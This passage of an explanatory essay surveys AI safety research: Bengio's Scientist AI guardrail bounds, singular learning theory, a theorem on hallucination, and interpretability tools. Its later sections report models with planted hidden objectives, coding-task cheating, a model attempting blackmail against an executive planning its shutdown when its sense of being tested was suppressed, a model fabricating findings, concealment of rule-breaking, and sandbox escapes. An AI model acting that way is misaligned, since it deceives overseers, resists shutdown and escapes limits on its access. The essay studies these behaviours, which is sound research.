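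Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simple game. An agent chose among ten levers whose payouts depended on one of 1,024 possible rules, and the machine exploded if a payout was too high, so the most rewarding levers were also dangerous. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 moves for each setting. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. Explosions were common when α was close to 1, and intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the posterior.

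In this game each rule had a prior probability of at most about 1 in 1,024, so a 90% guarantee would need an α below 0.0001. So the settings that let the agent do anything useful were probably outside the guarantee. The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of compute, because 1,024 rules are few enough for an exact calculation.

The 2026 paper addresses a separate worry, which is that training might by chance produce a Predictor that hides dangers. Its theorem states that, at every step of training,

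P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with roughly equal loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny by imagining a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm a hundred users, the guardrail might have to misjudge a hundred turns of conversation with each. If it made each mistake independently with a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

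However, a network's errors often share a cause. A Predictor that underestimates slow manipulation in general might misjudge all 10,000 turns, and the fraction of Predictors with that one fault might be closer to 1% than to 10^−20,000. The paper acknowledges that its estimate could fail if harmful errors line up with common directions of variation, and that nobody can calculate C or R directly. It suggests searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar loss, partly with a sampling method also used in singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of neural networks. Such a search could show that R is large but couldn't prove it small.

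### Where the guarantee could fail

Both of the 2024 bounds require the true theory to be on the list. Suppose the liquids don't explode but give off a poisonous gas, which neither A nor B allows for. More tests would then make the engineers more confident in whichever hypothesis fits better, and the guardrail could approve the mixture. When the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories that best predict the data, and these may still be wrong about the harm.

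Bengio's reply is to make the list extremely broad by letting hypotheses be computer programs of any length, which should cover any explanation a person could think of. This makes the assumption more plausible but weakens the bound. He suggests a prior probability proportional to 2^−L for a hypothesis that takes L bits to describe. If the truth takes 1,000 bits, α has to be below about δ × 2^−1,000, and the guardrail must consider almost every theory that the data haven't overwhelmingly refuted. Even if each observation halved a rival theory's probability relative to the truth, it would take about a thousand observations to dismiss a rival that started with the same probability as the truth. No number of observations would rule out rivals that predict the same observations, like the two accounts of the valve. The guardrail might then block nearly everything. The 2024 paper lists excessive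 caution among its open problems and suggests that a human mentor who demonstrates harmless actions might limit it.

The approximation may also fail where data are scarce. An exact posterior would be spread over many hypotheses there, so a guardrail that used it would be cautious. But a neural network can give a confident answer about a situation unlike anything in its training data. Bengio isn't very worried about false hypotheses that the network wrongly rates as plausible, since they only make the guardrail more cautious. The serious danger is a plausible hypothesis that the network has missed, because the network will hardly ever sample it and so the mistake will go undetected.

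He offers several remedies. Developers could train the network on hypotheses from a more exploratory model, and have it consider every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only what people also miss. The network could also spend longer on difficult questions, as the Go program AlphaGo does when it searches ahead to improve its first guess. For the errors that remain, the 2026 paper recommends wide safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. It also proves that, with enough compute, unjustified confidence becomes vanishingly rare on the questions people ask. But the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers to those questions converge to the posterior, which is the main thing a sceptic would doubt.

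A guardrail's rare errors matter more when an agent is searching for them. If the guardrail is overconfident about one action in a million, an agent that tries ten million variations will find, on average, ten that get through. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any program for labelling agents safe or unsafe is wrong about some agent, because an agent can run the program on itself and then act contrary to the label. This doesn't rule out Bengio's guardrail, which checks each action when the agent proposes it and can block any whose safety is uncertain. But his group lists agents learning to exploit the guardrail's errors as an open problem.

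Finally, somebody could turn the Predictor into an agent without retraining it. A short program could list the possible actions, use the Predictor to estimate how probable a given goal is after each one, carry out the action with the highest estimate, and repeat. If the goal is a cyberattack, an honest and accurate Predictor makes the attack more likely to succeed. Anyone with a copy of the parameters could run the Predictor without the guardrail.

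Bengio and colleagues accept that their theorem does not cover deliberate misuse or agents built on the Predictor. They want any agency to be in audited code, behind the guardrail. In *AI Scientists*, Bengio wrote that the danger of people building unsafe systems anyway was primarily political and legal, and thought it would need strong regulation and international agreements. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system. If an agent proposed a software patch, the Predictor could forecast the consequences, but the system would also need independent verification and operational controls.

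### Plans and results by late 2026

LawZero's main results so far are mathematical. The 2026 paper specifies what rewriting the training text must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm for doing it. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero said would be essential for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, thought Scientist AI could conceivably fit into the way companies now train their models, but said that finding out would take substantial experiments.

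The measurements come from simpler or different systems. Besides the lever game, LawZero reports experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence of a text, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of these disturbances during training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. This is useful evidence about the problem Bengio wants to solve, but it doesn't show that his solution works.

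LawZero's theorem may also not apply to its first product. According to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025), LawZero planned to start with open-source models. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate aim is a guardrail attached to existing models, with an entirely new model "maybe at the end". But the design in the 2026 paper doesn't start from a pretrained language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. The theorem therefore wouldn't apply to a guardrail made by fine-tuning one, although the guardrail might work well and the paper suggests that experiments of this kind could provide evidence for the approach.

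### One posterior for caution and capability

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". If so, companies would have less reason to avoid the safer design, but making the Predictor more accurate would also advance capabilities. LawZero expects Scientist AI to generate hypotheses and speed up research in medicine, cybersecurity and other fields. The 2026 paper also argues that a good enough Predictor would retain everything a language model needs to predict the next word. A developer could recover those predictions by asking how probable each continuation of a text is.

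Bengio points out that an agent can use the same posterior to choose an action that leads to a desired outcome and to reject one that might cause harm. At the chemical plant, a better posterior would help the agent find both the most productive mixture and the most dangerous one.

However, some improvements to the posterior matter more for the guardrail than for average predictions. The approximation lost only 0.1 on the evidence lower bound when it ignored hypothesis B, so a company that wanted better average predictions would have little reason to pay for a correction. But the same correction raises the guardrail's estimate of the risk of an explosion about fiftyfold. Methods for finding improbable but catastrophic hypotheses should therefore be differentially safer than methods that make Bayesian inference faster or more accurate in general. The 2024 paper lists an efficient search for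 such hypotheses as an open problem.

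## What learning theory has contributed to safety

Bengio's bounds on harm are unusual in learning theory, where most theorems are about ordinary mistakes. A typical theorem gives a limit on how much worse a system can do on new data than on its training examples.

### A classical guarantee

Suppose a bank has 1,000 candidate rules for spotting fraudulent payments and 10,000 labelled payments to test them on. For any single rule, the probability that its error rate on new payments exceeds its error rate on n examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). If H is the list of rules and |H| is its length, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most |H| times as large. Setting that equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds for every rule at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

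error on new data ≤ error on the examples + √[(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n]

With δ = 5%, the last term is about 0.022. If the best rule gets 3% of the examples wrong, the bank can be 95% confident that this rule will get no more than about 5.2% of new payments wrong, even though the bank chose it after seeing how all the rules did on the examples.

If we replace the list with a neural network that has 10 million 16-bit parameters, the number of possible settings is 2^160,000,000. With a million training examples, the last term is about 7.4, so the bound allows an error rate of more than 700%. The bound is true but useless, since many networks of that size do well on new data.

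Language models have more data for each parameter, but tokens in the same document depend heavily on one another, so they help less than the same number of independent examples would. For the small Llama model that Meta trained on roughly 3,200 tokens per parameter, the last term would be about 4 percentage points if every token were independent, but about 130 points if only whole documents of 1,000 tokens were.

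The bound is so loose because it depends on how many hypotheses the system could have chosen, not on which one it chose. If neither makes any training errors, a network that has found the pattern in its data gets the same bound as one that has memorised the answers. Simon and colleagues report that modern statisticians suspect that deep learning has a built-in bias towards simple functions that generalise well, but nobody has worked out how this bias arises in real networks.

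The second limitation, which is more serious for safety, is that even a tight bound applies only to data from the same source as the examples. The bank's guarantee no longer holds if criminals change their methods. Similarly, if a chatbot's examples all come from conversations that people supervised, the theorem doesn't cover how it will behave unsupervised, however many examples there are.

### Which solution a learner prefers

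Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, takes account of which solution a network has found. It starts from the fact that many parameter settings can compute the same function. The Bayesian posterior favours regions of parameter space with low free energy, which is minus the logarithm of a region's total weight in the posterior before normalisation. Near a solution w₀, after n examples,

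F_n ≈ n L_n(w₀) + λ log n

where L_n(w₀) is the average loss on the examples and λ is the learning coefficient. The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second penalises complexity, because λ measures how tightly the data pin down the parameters around the solution.

More exactly, as ε shrinks, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. If a model has two parameters, u and v, and its loss is u² + v², these settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is (u + v)², a rise in u can cancel a fall in v, so the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. A model whose d parameters are all determined by the data has λ = d/2, and every direction the data leave free lowers λ.

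Suppose a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one, but its λ is lower by 10. After 1,000 examples, the complex solution's better accuracy lowers its free energy by 10 units relative to the simple one, but its complexity raises it by 69, so the posterior strongly favours the simple solution. The two break even at about 9,100 examples. Between 500 examples before that point and 500 after it, the odds shift from more than 80 to one for the simple solution to more than 80 to one against it. The theory therefore predicts that a Bayesian learner can switch abruptly from one solution to another as data accumulate.

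If two solutions fit the data equally well, the Bayesian posterior favours the one with the lower λ. The classical bound can't distinguish Ngo's two models, which have identical test records although only one values honesty. Singular learning theory could in principle predict which of them a Bayesian learner would become. However, companies don't train networks by Bayesian inference. The idea that ordinary training finds the solutions the posterior favours is still a hypothesis, as Wang and Murfet (2026) acknowledge in *Patterning*, though it has some support.

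Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by sampling. A program starts at the trained parameters w* and repeatedly takes a small step down the gradient, adds random noise and pulls the parameters back towards where they started. It records the loss along the way. The estimate is

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

where β controls how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. If the data leave most directions free, the noise can move the parameters a long way without raising the loss, and the estimate stays low. For example, if nβ is 1,000 and the average loss is 2.05 compared with 2.00 at the start, λ is about 50, as if the data had pinned down 100 parameters.

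### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this estimate to follow networks through training. They trained a language model with about 3 million parameters, marked a boundary wherever the curve of λ levelled off, and then looked for changes in the model that matched the boundaries.

| Training steps | What changed in the language model |
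|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common short phrases and began to use the position of each token |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some components began to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which copy from earlier in the text, formed |
| After 17,000 | They found no significant change |

Repeated runs gave similar boundaries. The team didn't need to know beforehand what the model would learn, so the method would be useful for noticing new abilities that nobody had thought to test for.

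A second, much smaller model is more interesting for safety. It was given pairs of numbers produced by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next one. Between about 40,000 and 320,000 training steps, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and the estimate of λ fell markedly. An engineer watching only the average loss would have seen steady progress. But the drop in λ showed only that something was changing, and the team still had to test the model on unusual inputs to learn what it was.

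Those falls in λ also fit poorly with the theory's standard account, in which learners move from simple solutions to complex ones, as in the case with 9,100 examples. Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem, and they don't claim that other models go through the same stages or that changes in λ cause changes in behaviour. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, a 2026 paper, extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards and predicts that they too should progress in stages, from simple policies that fall well short of the best possible reward to complex ones that come closer.

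### Larger models

Timaeus, a non-profit that applies singular learning theory to AI safety, reported in its review of 2024 that it had scaled the main techniques to models with billions of parameters. It said this had removed its main doubts about whether the techniques were practical. Researchers have since applied the estimate and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores another model's answers during training.

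The sampler can run on a large model without producing a meaningful result. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) found in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that, with the usual settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the neighbourhood of the trained solution. When they pulled the samples back hard enough to preserve the predictions, the result reflected the pull almost entirely.

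They therefore designed a version that stays within the conditions where the predictions hold, and tested it against an independent account of the same model, Pythia-1B, a research model with 154 saved checkpoints. The team first identified the circuit that chooses the right closing bracket by altering the outputs of the model's components. Then they measured the geometry of the loss around all 144 components at every checkpoint.

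The two accounts partly agreed. When a component's effect on the answers changed, its Fisher information, an older and simpler measure of how steeply the loss rises around the trained parameters, tended to change too. The median correlation was 0.51, but it came largely from a trend across the whole model. The number of pinned-down directions, the measurement closest to λ, was more informative about individual components, but it didn't track the growth of a component already in the circuit. This is the first such test in a pretrained language model, and it gives only moderate support to the hope that developers could watch for new mechanisms by tracking λ.

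### Choosing what a network learns

Wang and Murfet, who both work at Timaeus, want to use the theory to shape a model as well as observe it. Their starting point is susceptibility, the amount by which a measurement of a model's internal structure shifts when one piece of training data gets slightly more weight. If the matrix χ holds all the susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data weights shifts the measurements by

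dμ = χ dh

A developer can choose the shift dμ and solve for the weights. Wang and Murfet call this patterning.

The researchers first changed the weight of the tokens most closely tied to induction heads in the 3-million-parameter language model, training four models at each setting. When these tokens had zero weight, induction heads hardly formed. When they had four times their usual weight, the heads formed sooner, and a model often had three instead of one or two.

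The second experiment is closer to what safety researchers want. A network had to decide whether strings of brackets were correctly formed. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. Wang and Murfet looked for strings that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other, added similar strings to the data, and trained 100 networks on each version of the data. They then tested the networks on strings like "))((".

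| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted kind of string |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With added strings meant to favour counting | 0.4% |
| With added strings meant to favour nesting | 49.7% |

Both rules give the same answer on every added string, so the researchers changed how the networks treated unfamiliar cases without showing them any. The classical bound can't address this. The strings in the last row worked for a reason the researchers hadn't predicted. They were meant to make counting more complex, but they lowered λ for both rules, and more for nesting.

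The method also depended on having examples of both outcomes. Wang and Murfet measured 30 fully trained networks, and knew which rule each had learned because they could test it on the omitted strings. Nobody has a comparable test to distinguish an honest language model from one that behaves honestly only when watched. A developer who had one could learn a great deal just by running it on the model.

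Patterning could easily advance capabilities too. Induction heads help a model learn from the text in its context, and the same calculation was used both to delay them and to make them form earlier. Choosing better training data has also been one of the main ways to make training cheaper. But Wang and Murfet don't report a saving in compute, and speeding up one circuit in a tiny model is far from making a large model cheaper to train. Other researchers have used the sampling method for a more clearly protective purpose. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses it to detect anomalies by estimating how strongly particular training examples influence a model's output.

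None of these studies reports that a company trained, tested or restricted a deployed model differently as a result. In 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute founded Resolution, a non-profit that will work on several kinds of alignment theory. Resolution acknowledged in its launch announcement that no existing non-profit working on such theory has yet succeeded in "affecting how deep learning works at frontier scale". It hopes to influence the later stages of training in the near term, and plans to publish openly by default after reviewing each result for possible misuse.

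### Why language models make things up

When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use computational learning theory to argue that such errors follow from the statistics of training and persist because of how developers grade models.

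Their theorem links writing to a simpler task, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count it as accepting a statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. If it misjudges a share m of the test, then the share of errors in the text it generates satisfies

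error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and their actual frequency.

To prove this, suppose the model rejects a share r of the valid statements and accepts a share a of the errors, so that 2m = r + a. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so these errors make up at least a share a of the model's output. The model must also give the statements it rejects a total probability within δ of r. The valid statements among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

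A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If a model misjudges 10% of the test and δ is 1%, at least 18% of its answers are wrong.

When facts follow no pattern, the model can't do well on the test unless it has seen them. The theory therefore predicts an error rate of at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The number of facts seen once can be used to estimate how many the model never saw, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays appear once and there are 100 million training examples, the lower bound on the error rate is about 18% minus δ.

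The theorem doesn't depend on the model's architecture or on predicting one word at a time, and it holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. But it doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated as a model of the training text, so δ would be large and the bound wouldn't imply any errors. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual pretraining objective tends to keep δ small, so they expect errors from a model that has only been pretrained.

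The theorem's definition of an error is also limited. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala does not define truth apart from the data, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. It treats a wrong birthday and a wrong dose of medicine as equally serious. It also doesn't cover deliberate deception, which people who worry about misaligned AI fear most.

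### Marking tests differently

Later training could teach a model to admit uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues think this is hard because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing never scores worse than saying "I don't know", and usually scores better. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

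They propose telling the model in each question to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A model with a probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a mistake costs nine points.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One leaves the other 40 blank, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right.

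| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Guessing | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | −200 |

The usual score ranks the guessing model first, and the proposed scores reverse the order. Kalai and colleagues want to change the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence alongside all the others. Giving a model a search engine doesn't solve the problem, since the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails.

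This remedy would make models both more reliable and more useful. A lawyer would rather have a system that reports it can't find a precedent than one that invents a case, and would probably pay more for it. Better products bring in money that can pay for larger training runs, so the spillover is partly commercial. An AI agent that can detect its own uncertainty can also stop to check its work, which makes it more capable at long tasks. But the new scoring doesn't teach a model any fact it lacked or reduce the compute it needs, so its spillover is milder than that of proposals to reduce "slop" by improving AI's understanding of complex subjects. It probably brings dangerous capabilities nearer by much less than a cheaper training method would, if at all.

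The paper offers an explanation of why models hallucinate and proposes a new way to score them, but it doesn't report training a model under that scoring. Developers had already reduced some hallucinations by training on human feedback, without this theory. Three of the four authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation, so the idea could easily reach a company able to use it. But a company would rank lower on the existing leaderboards if its models abstained while its rivals' models guessed.

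### Whether results on small systems carry over

Sceptics object that theorists understand only very primitive systems compared with large language models. This objection applies far more to singular learning theory than to the hallucination theorem. Kalai and colleagues ignore how a model works inside, so their bound holds for a model of any size but can't be used to predict which false statement a particular model will make. Singular learning theory is meant to describe a model's internals, so researchers have to check it again at each new scale. Ji and colleagues' trouble with the sampler shows how an estimate that works on small networks can fail on a larger one.

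Simon and colleagues accept that building theory up to large language models will take considerable time, but argue that "local theories" of small parts of deep learning already help with large models, even though no theory explains a whole model. They cite scaling laws, hyperparameter transfer, new optimisers and methods for tracing a model's output to the training data behind it. By analogy, they say that knowing about atoms helps in almost every science, even those that never calculate anything atom by atom.

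Simon and colleagues also give a reason to expect more results like this. Networks with different designs and training data often develop similar internal representations, and the similarity grows as models get larger and better. If that holds generally, a theory might need to describe only what the networks have in common. The evidence is disputed, since recent work found the apparent similarity depends on how researchers measure it. They also expect their theory to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. Bracket puzzles may therefore be a poor guide to large models, even if those models follow simple laws.

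The reply refutes the claim that theory of simple systems can't help with large ones. It shows less about safety, because most of its examples save compute or tuning. The exception is tracing outputs to training data, which could help a developer find the source of a dangerous behaviour. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares AI with the steam engine, as LeCun did, but concludes that people needed a science of engines to prevent disasters. That science also explained the efficiency of engines, so the comparison suggests that a theory good enough to prevent accidents would improve performance too.

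Resolution acknowledges that the sceptics' objection applies to its own work. It expects its theories and proofs to be "toy", so even a formal proof would leave doubts that an experiment could reduce. One of its aims is to prove that a training method would make unsafe behaviour acceptably rare, given enough data and training time. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution therefore intends to make assumptions about training, prove what follows from them, and then bring actual practice as close to them as it can. It has the money to try this. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and compute needs.

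## What looking inside trained models has contributed to safety and to capability

While learning theorists start from simplified systems and hope to work up to large models, interpretability researchers take a large model that already works and try to find out what it computes. They often study the models that companies sell, so a company can use their findings immediately to catch misbehaviour or build a better product.

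### Features and circuits

Each layer of a language model represents each token of a text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of these activations that correspond to concepts. Because concepts overlap in a network's neurons, researchers often find features by training a sparse autoencoder rather than examining one neuron at a time. The autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds the activations from a few features out of a very long list. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and work out what it probably stands for.

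A circuit is the series of steps by which a model computes one feature from others. Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it first combines the information that the current token is "Jordan" and the previous one was "Michael". It uses the combination to look up stored facts, including basketball and Chicago, before the text has mentioned sport. At the end of the phrase it retrieves "basketball". Finding the features shows a researcher that the model represents basketball at the word "Jordan". Finding the circuit also shows how the model computed this, which helps to predict what it would do with another name.

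### The Jacobian lens

The paper that Nanda was commenting on came from Anthropic in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a cheap way to read some of a model's features as words. They made tiny changes to the activations h at layer ℓ and token t, and calculated how much the final layer changed at that token and every later one. They then averaged the result over a thousand texts:

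J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t for t′ ≥ t

To read a new activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ and feed the result into the model's own last step, which turns final activations into a score for each token:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W_U converts them into scores and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose raising one activation by 0.01 raises the score of "spider" by 0.03 in one text and 0.01 in another. The average effect is 2 per unit, so if that activation is 1.5 in a new text, it adds 3 to the score of "spider" before rescaling. The result is a ranked list of words the model has become more likely to output, now or later.

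The lens finds steps that the model never writes down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the lens, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model was using that pattern to reach its answer. When they removed the most active patterns of this kind throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing.

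The paper compares these patterns to the "global workspace" in neuroscience, a shared channel that makes information available to many parts of the brain at once. Nanda found that comparison the least interesting claim, but he was persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results. His team replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, and it lists concepts without showing how they relate. Some processing also bypasses the patterns it reads. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" while a model was reading a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but went on writing in Spanish. They warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the lens in the same way.

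### Planted goals and staged temptations

Researchers can test such a tool properly only if they know what it should find. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a model to have a secret aim. The model learned that the systems scoring its answers had biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and learned to satisfy them while concealing this from users. Teams then tried to discover the aim, either with access to the model's internals or with access only to its outputs.

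Gurnee and colleagues later applied the lens to the same model. They recorded whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 words just as the model began to answer. The words appeared consistently, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared in a version of the model without the secret aim. The logit lens, an older method that skips the averaging step, found neither word. An auditor who had never thought to ask for recipes would therefore have had a clue to the secret aim. But the researchers knew which two words to look for, and in their examples most of the listed words were ordinary ones, such as "chat" and "assistant".

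A second test used a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the lens before the model had written any code. On requests unrelated to coding, the lens showed no sign of the problem, so an auditor using it would have had to examine coding requests to find the cheating.

The same team also examined models that Anthropic had released. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early on, so the researchers suppressed the patterns for about 30 such words and ran the scenario again. This time the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

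Tests of behaviour alone can't easily produce this kind of result. Someone who saw only the first 180 runs would have concluded that the model was safe in this situation, when its good behaviour depended partly on signs that the situation was a test. The lens was less important for noticing those signs, because in 71% of the original runs the model had written in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. Nanda also doubts that the experiment isolates the cause, because suppressing the word "test" makes a model less likely to write it, and what a model writes affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect.

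In another case, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported findings it had made up instead. The lens's output included "injection" and "fake", which suggests that the model had classified the results as an attempt to manipulate it. Nanda said he wouldn't have thought of that explanation from reading the transcript. He expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting explanations that an investigator can then check by other means.

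It is much less suitable as an alarm. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple score from two words, "fictional" and "simulation", to measure how strongly a model's activations mark a situation as a test. They compared it with a more computationally demanding tool that translates activations into sentences. That tool flagged 198 of about 94,000 points in audit transcripts. In a sample, a flagged point had an 85% chance of scoring higher than an unflagged one. A score of that quality might catch 80% of the flagged points but also pick out 25% of the rest, which would be 158 correct alarms and about 23,450 false ones. The researchers offered the score only as a proof of concept and expect that more words would improve it. The tool they compared it with may also be wrong about some of the 198.

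### Training a model on its reflections

The lens also led to a new way of training. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts in that situation. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks and asked it to reflect. They trained it to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles, but never trained it on the tasks themselves. Then they tested it without asking it to reflect.

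In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had invented a software bug. In the other, it played a professional with secret instructions to deceive the user. Another language model scored the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

| Test | Before training | After training | After training, with the patterns for ethical words suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of an invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
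| Secret instructions to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The last column is good evidence that the training worked largely through the patterns the researchers had identified, at least on the first test. On the second test, suppressing such patterns also made the untrained model more deceptive (0.48), so some of the change has another cause. Nanda admired the method but thought other theories of how models work could also have inspired it.

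This is the clearest recent case of researchers using a finding about a model's internals to improve its training, and the technique could easily be used to improve capabilities. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as general-purpose. They applied it to ethical principles, but they cite related work that trained models on reasoning text to teach them strategies for solving tasks. A company could replace the principles with advice on finding bugs. The technique may also make the lens harder to rely on. Training puts words such as "honest" into the list that an auditor would read, so the auditor would need further tests to know whether the model's behaviour still matched those words.

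### Inspection before release

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports how the company tested the model, calls interpretability methods "practical tools for investigating model behavior" and describes experiments with several of them, including sparse autoencoders.

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, also in 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an online digest of that model's card, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and found features they labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b* of the digest describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and looked for such features. Early versions of the model sometimes broke rules and covered it up. The digest's *Overview* reports that features for concealment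 and manipulation were active when they did.

This was useful evidence about intent, but it wasn't the reason for the release decision. According to the system card, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its large increase in capabilities. The digest specifies the model's ability to attack computer systems, which ordinary performance tests had revealed.

In an internal experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, researchers suppressed the model's representations of being tested, much as in the blackmail scenario. According to allthings.how, deceptive behaviour then increased by more than it had in earlier models, and Anthropic hadn't fully resolved the problem when it released the model.

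Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows roughly how much weight such evidence could carry. It gives four arguments that severe, unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Three concern earlier models and how Anthropic trains its models. The fourth is the alignment assessment, where Anthropic used interpretability for Opus 4.6. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's decisions about risk categories come down to "vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes an overall judgement, though he thinks most of these decisions are good. If he is right about the process, outsiders can't tell how much a finding about a model's internals counted.

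Evidence from inside a model may matter more as tests of behaviour become harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in which a model could succeed mostly by breaking out of a restricted environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the environment in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But remarks that it might be under test were also more common in its output than in that of any other recent Claude model. The lower figure could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. This is a practical case of the problem in Ngo's thought experiment, where two models have identical test records but one is honest and the other responds to the fact that people check. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to repeat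 the scenarios with the model's representations of being tested suppressed.

### Induction heads and new architectures
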